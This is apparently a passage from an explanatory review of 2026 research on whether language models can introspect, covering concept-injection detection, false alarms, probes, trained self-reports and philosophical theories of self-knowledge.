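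Detection appears at a particular stage of training. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, published versions from several stages. After learning to predict text, and again after learning to imitate good answers, the model could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. It first could after preference training, in which it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Macar and colleagues then gave the imitation-stage model different kinds of further training:

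| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 points |
| Comparing better and worse answers | +14.4 points |
| The same comparison with the marks shuffled | +0.6 points |
| The same comparison with the marks reversed | −21.8 points |

A negative figure means that the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were. The ability to detect them came from comparing answers, and the subject of the answers hardly mattered, since pairs from any single field produced some of this ability. Nobody had set out to teach the model this. Further training can also make the ability much stronger, so models may be able to detect injections better than they do by default.

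### Noticing without knowing what

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two in very large open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama), using 821 concepts. Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections at its best layer for detection, but it did not name more than 14 per cent of the concepts correctly at any layer. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, injecting "guitar" should at least have led to related guesses such as "piano".

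Other experiments also separated detection from naming. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model named the right concept much less often at many layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer on average, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model probably detects a disturbance and starts guessing, and it names the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes that word into the answer. If so, a correct name is not evidence that the model recognised its own thought.

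Some claims of detection were false too. At many layers, Qwen answered yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At a layer where it did better when asked about itself, a strong injection still led it to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself than to these control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it can introspect. But its detection rates look less impressive compared with these controls than with trials without any injection, which produced no false alarms.

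The circuit in Gemma suggests how a model could detect a change without identifying it. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on much the same gates, so the model's "yes" gives little information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare their finding to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people have a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was.

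### Success without looking inside

A model may also seem to report its activations when it is really relying on the input text. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations as it read them. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and it labelled new ones much better than chance. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave such labels to simple classifiers that used only the lists of numbers representing the input words before the model's first layer. The classifiers matched or beat the model. When the researchers instead grouped sentences by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

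They found the same with a test of whether models can report which of two conflicting claims influences them more. For example, a model may have learned in training that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt gives it as Rome. Classifiers given only the two city names did at least as well as the models, so the tests can be passed without privileged access. The models might still have used it, but their success is not evidence that they did.

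Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with or without an injection. But in Lindsey's experiment every injected trial is also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. They report that four open-weight models often mistook these prompts for injections.

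The detailed results are more mixed. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose between "injection", "prompt" and "neither", it scored close to chance and favoured "injection". Qwen-3-32B favoured "neither", so its main error was missing both prompts and injections rather than confusing them. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot access those models' activations.

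Being wrong about the source of a state does not mean being unaware of the state. A person can be aware of a craving without knowing whether hunger or an advertisement caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this and conclude only that Lindsey's experiment does not show that models detect interventions as such.

### An alarm or a monitor?

Their deeper objection would apply even to a model that never confused the two. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If the usual length is 100 and the threshold is 105, adding a vector of length 50 at right angles gives

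√(100² + 50²) ≈ 112

and the rule prints its message. The report is accurate, it depends on the alteration, and it does not go through any earlier text. The rule therefore meets Lindsey's first three criteria, but it has no more self-knowledge than a thermostat.

Singh and colleagues therefore require more than privileged access. Under their second-order condition, the report must come from a representation about another of the system's states, such as "my answer was a guess". This is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion. Using activations as input is not enough, because a language model does that in every task, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

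Accurate reports alone cannot show that a system meets the condition, much as successful predictions could not settle the logical problem in research on animals. An experiment can, however, distinguish a true monitor of interventions from the threshold rule:

| | Length above 105 | Length of 105 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **A researcher altered the activations** | Both report a change | Only the monitor reports it |
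| **Nobody altered them** | Only the rule reports a change | Neither reports one |

A more elaborate rule might pass this test too, so Singh and colleagues suggest further evidence, such as a signal that responds to several kinds of disturbance and that the model uses for other purposes, like becoming more cautious. They admit they have no direct test of the condition.

### Finding where the change was made

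Several studies published between September and November 2026 bear on these objections. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task more exact. The model sees ten labelled words, the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must answer with a label or "none". The researchers score only the first fragment of the answer, so the model cannot draw on text it has already written and no second model has to grade it. On average, three fairly small models chose the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiment, at 11 to 37 per cent.

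Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They gave the gate heads activations from an injection at one word, and the router heads activations from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' word in about 39 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in only 3 to 5 per cent. Returning the gate heads to normal made position reports much rarer, even when the router heads carried a position.

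In reply to Singh, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is itself a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on an internal change and is not a direct translation of it. Their circuit does have a separate step between locating a change and reporting it. But a burglar alarm also has separate parts for controlling the bell and selecting which room number to light up, so having two parts doesn't mean that a system represents its own state as a state.

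They also argue that their models are not general anomaly detectors, because the models almost never gave the correct position for random vectors of the same size. The comparison is uneven, since they kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials but did not select the random vectors. A larger model does find random vectors. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences, using concepts in half the trials and random vectors in the other half. OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, so even if it was right on every concept, it must have been right on at least about 79 per cent of the random vectors.

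This version of OLMo had not had any preference training, so locating a change and answering yes or no about one are probably different abilities. Rubin and colleagues also showed that locating a change requires little. They trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion fragments of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
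| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early model's 11.1 per cent is exactly chance. The probe reached 37 per cent before training, when the network's weights were still random. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to read, and the model later learns to report it. A model that succeeds has learned to use this trace, but it may not be able to inspect the rest of its processing.

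A model can be affected by an internal state that it doesn't report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain state" changed a model's behavior, and a probe could read the state from the activations where the answer forms. Yet the model did not report the state more often than in matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent, though these results are not evidence about whether the model felt anything.

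### Tying reports to the states they describe

In ordinary use, nobody adds vectors to a model's activations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore studied preferences that a model acquires in training. The model learns to choose for invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. The value of each machine to him is

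U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where each x is an attribute such as noise or price, and each p is a randomly chosen weight. The model sees only which machine Samsa prefers, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask how heavily it weighted each attribute. Common sense is no help, because the weights are random.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it could accurately describe how it made its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a question about weights.

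To find out whether reports and choices had a common cause, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one started from the 1,000-step version of Qwen and the other from the 3,000-step version. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones.

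This is the most direct evidence so far that an accurate self-report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. However, it distinguishes only groups of models, not individual ones. The accurate models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate model one standard deviation below their average would look like a typical inaccurate model. An accurate model with that score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but has a separate cause. Also, all the accurate models were built from one version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones from another, so some other difference between the two versions may have contributed to the result.

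Even if the model's choices and reports have a common cause, that cause may not be self-knowledge. The questions include an instruction to imagine being Samsa, so the model may have stored a fact about what Samsa likes and used it both to choose and to report. A useful control would be to ask what Samsa cares about, without mentioning the model's own decisions.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, chose a much simpler state, the activation of a single neuron (one of the units in a layer) at a particular word. They trained small models to report this number by showing them correct values. The models did well on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a different one while the model was reading, which makes it possible to tell several kinds of reporting apart:

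| Reports of natural values | Reports of replaced values | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Guessing the value from the text |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Detecting interference without reading the natural state |
| Accurate | Accurate | Reporting the state itself |

Ordinary training mostly produced guessing, especially for neurons in late layers. Tang and colleagues then replaced values during training as well, and trained the models to minimise

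w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in the model's ordinary output)

where w and β set how much each part counts. Guessing from the text no longer works well, because the text contains no information about a randomly chosen replacement. The new models followed replaced values much more closely, without becoming worse at reporting natural ones. They also did better on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali.

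Training can therefore make a model's report depend on the state it describes, but it did so only for the neurons and layers used in training. Tang and colleagues say that their models translate a state directly into a number, so the result does not show whether models meet the second-order condition.

### Does self-knowledge have to be second-order?

Some theories of human self-knowledge require second-order representations. The philosophers David Armstrong and William Lycan described introspection as an inner sense that scans the mind, and David Rosenthal as having thoughts about one's thoughts. Other theories, such as Carruthers's account of self-interpretation, need no inner monitor. Alex Byrne holds that we often learn what we believe by considering the world. For example, I can find out whether I believe it will rain by asking myself whether it will rain.

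A language model could easily use Byrne's method. If someone asks whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it can work out what the capital is and answer accordingly. It would be unfair to require an inner monitor for this, since people may not use one either. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that theories like Byrne's are easier to satisfy. They are challenging the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own activations. They don't attribute this claim to Lindsey, but they think the phrase "introspective awareness" suggests it. Their condition is a fair test of that claim, but it would be unfair to use it as a definition of introspection.

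Neither Byrne's method nor Carruthers's explains how a model detects an injection, though. A model can't learn from facts about the world whether someone has altered its activations, and before it begins its answer it has no behaviour of its own to interpret, so it must be using some internal signal. If introspection only means reporting a state because one is in it, the models that did better than their controls can introspect about the presence of a disturbance, though mostly not about its content. The signal they use may indicate only that something is abnormal.

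How the model uses the signal could help to decide this. A researcher might disturb a model's activations while it solves a sum, then let it check its answer or move on. Some disturbances would spoil the calculation without changing the length of the activations, while others would increase the length without doing harm. A model following a threshold rule based on length would check after the harmless disturbances, whereas a model that monitors its own calculation should check after the ones that spoiled it.
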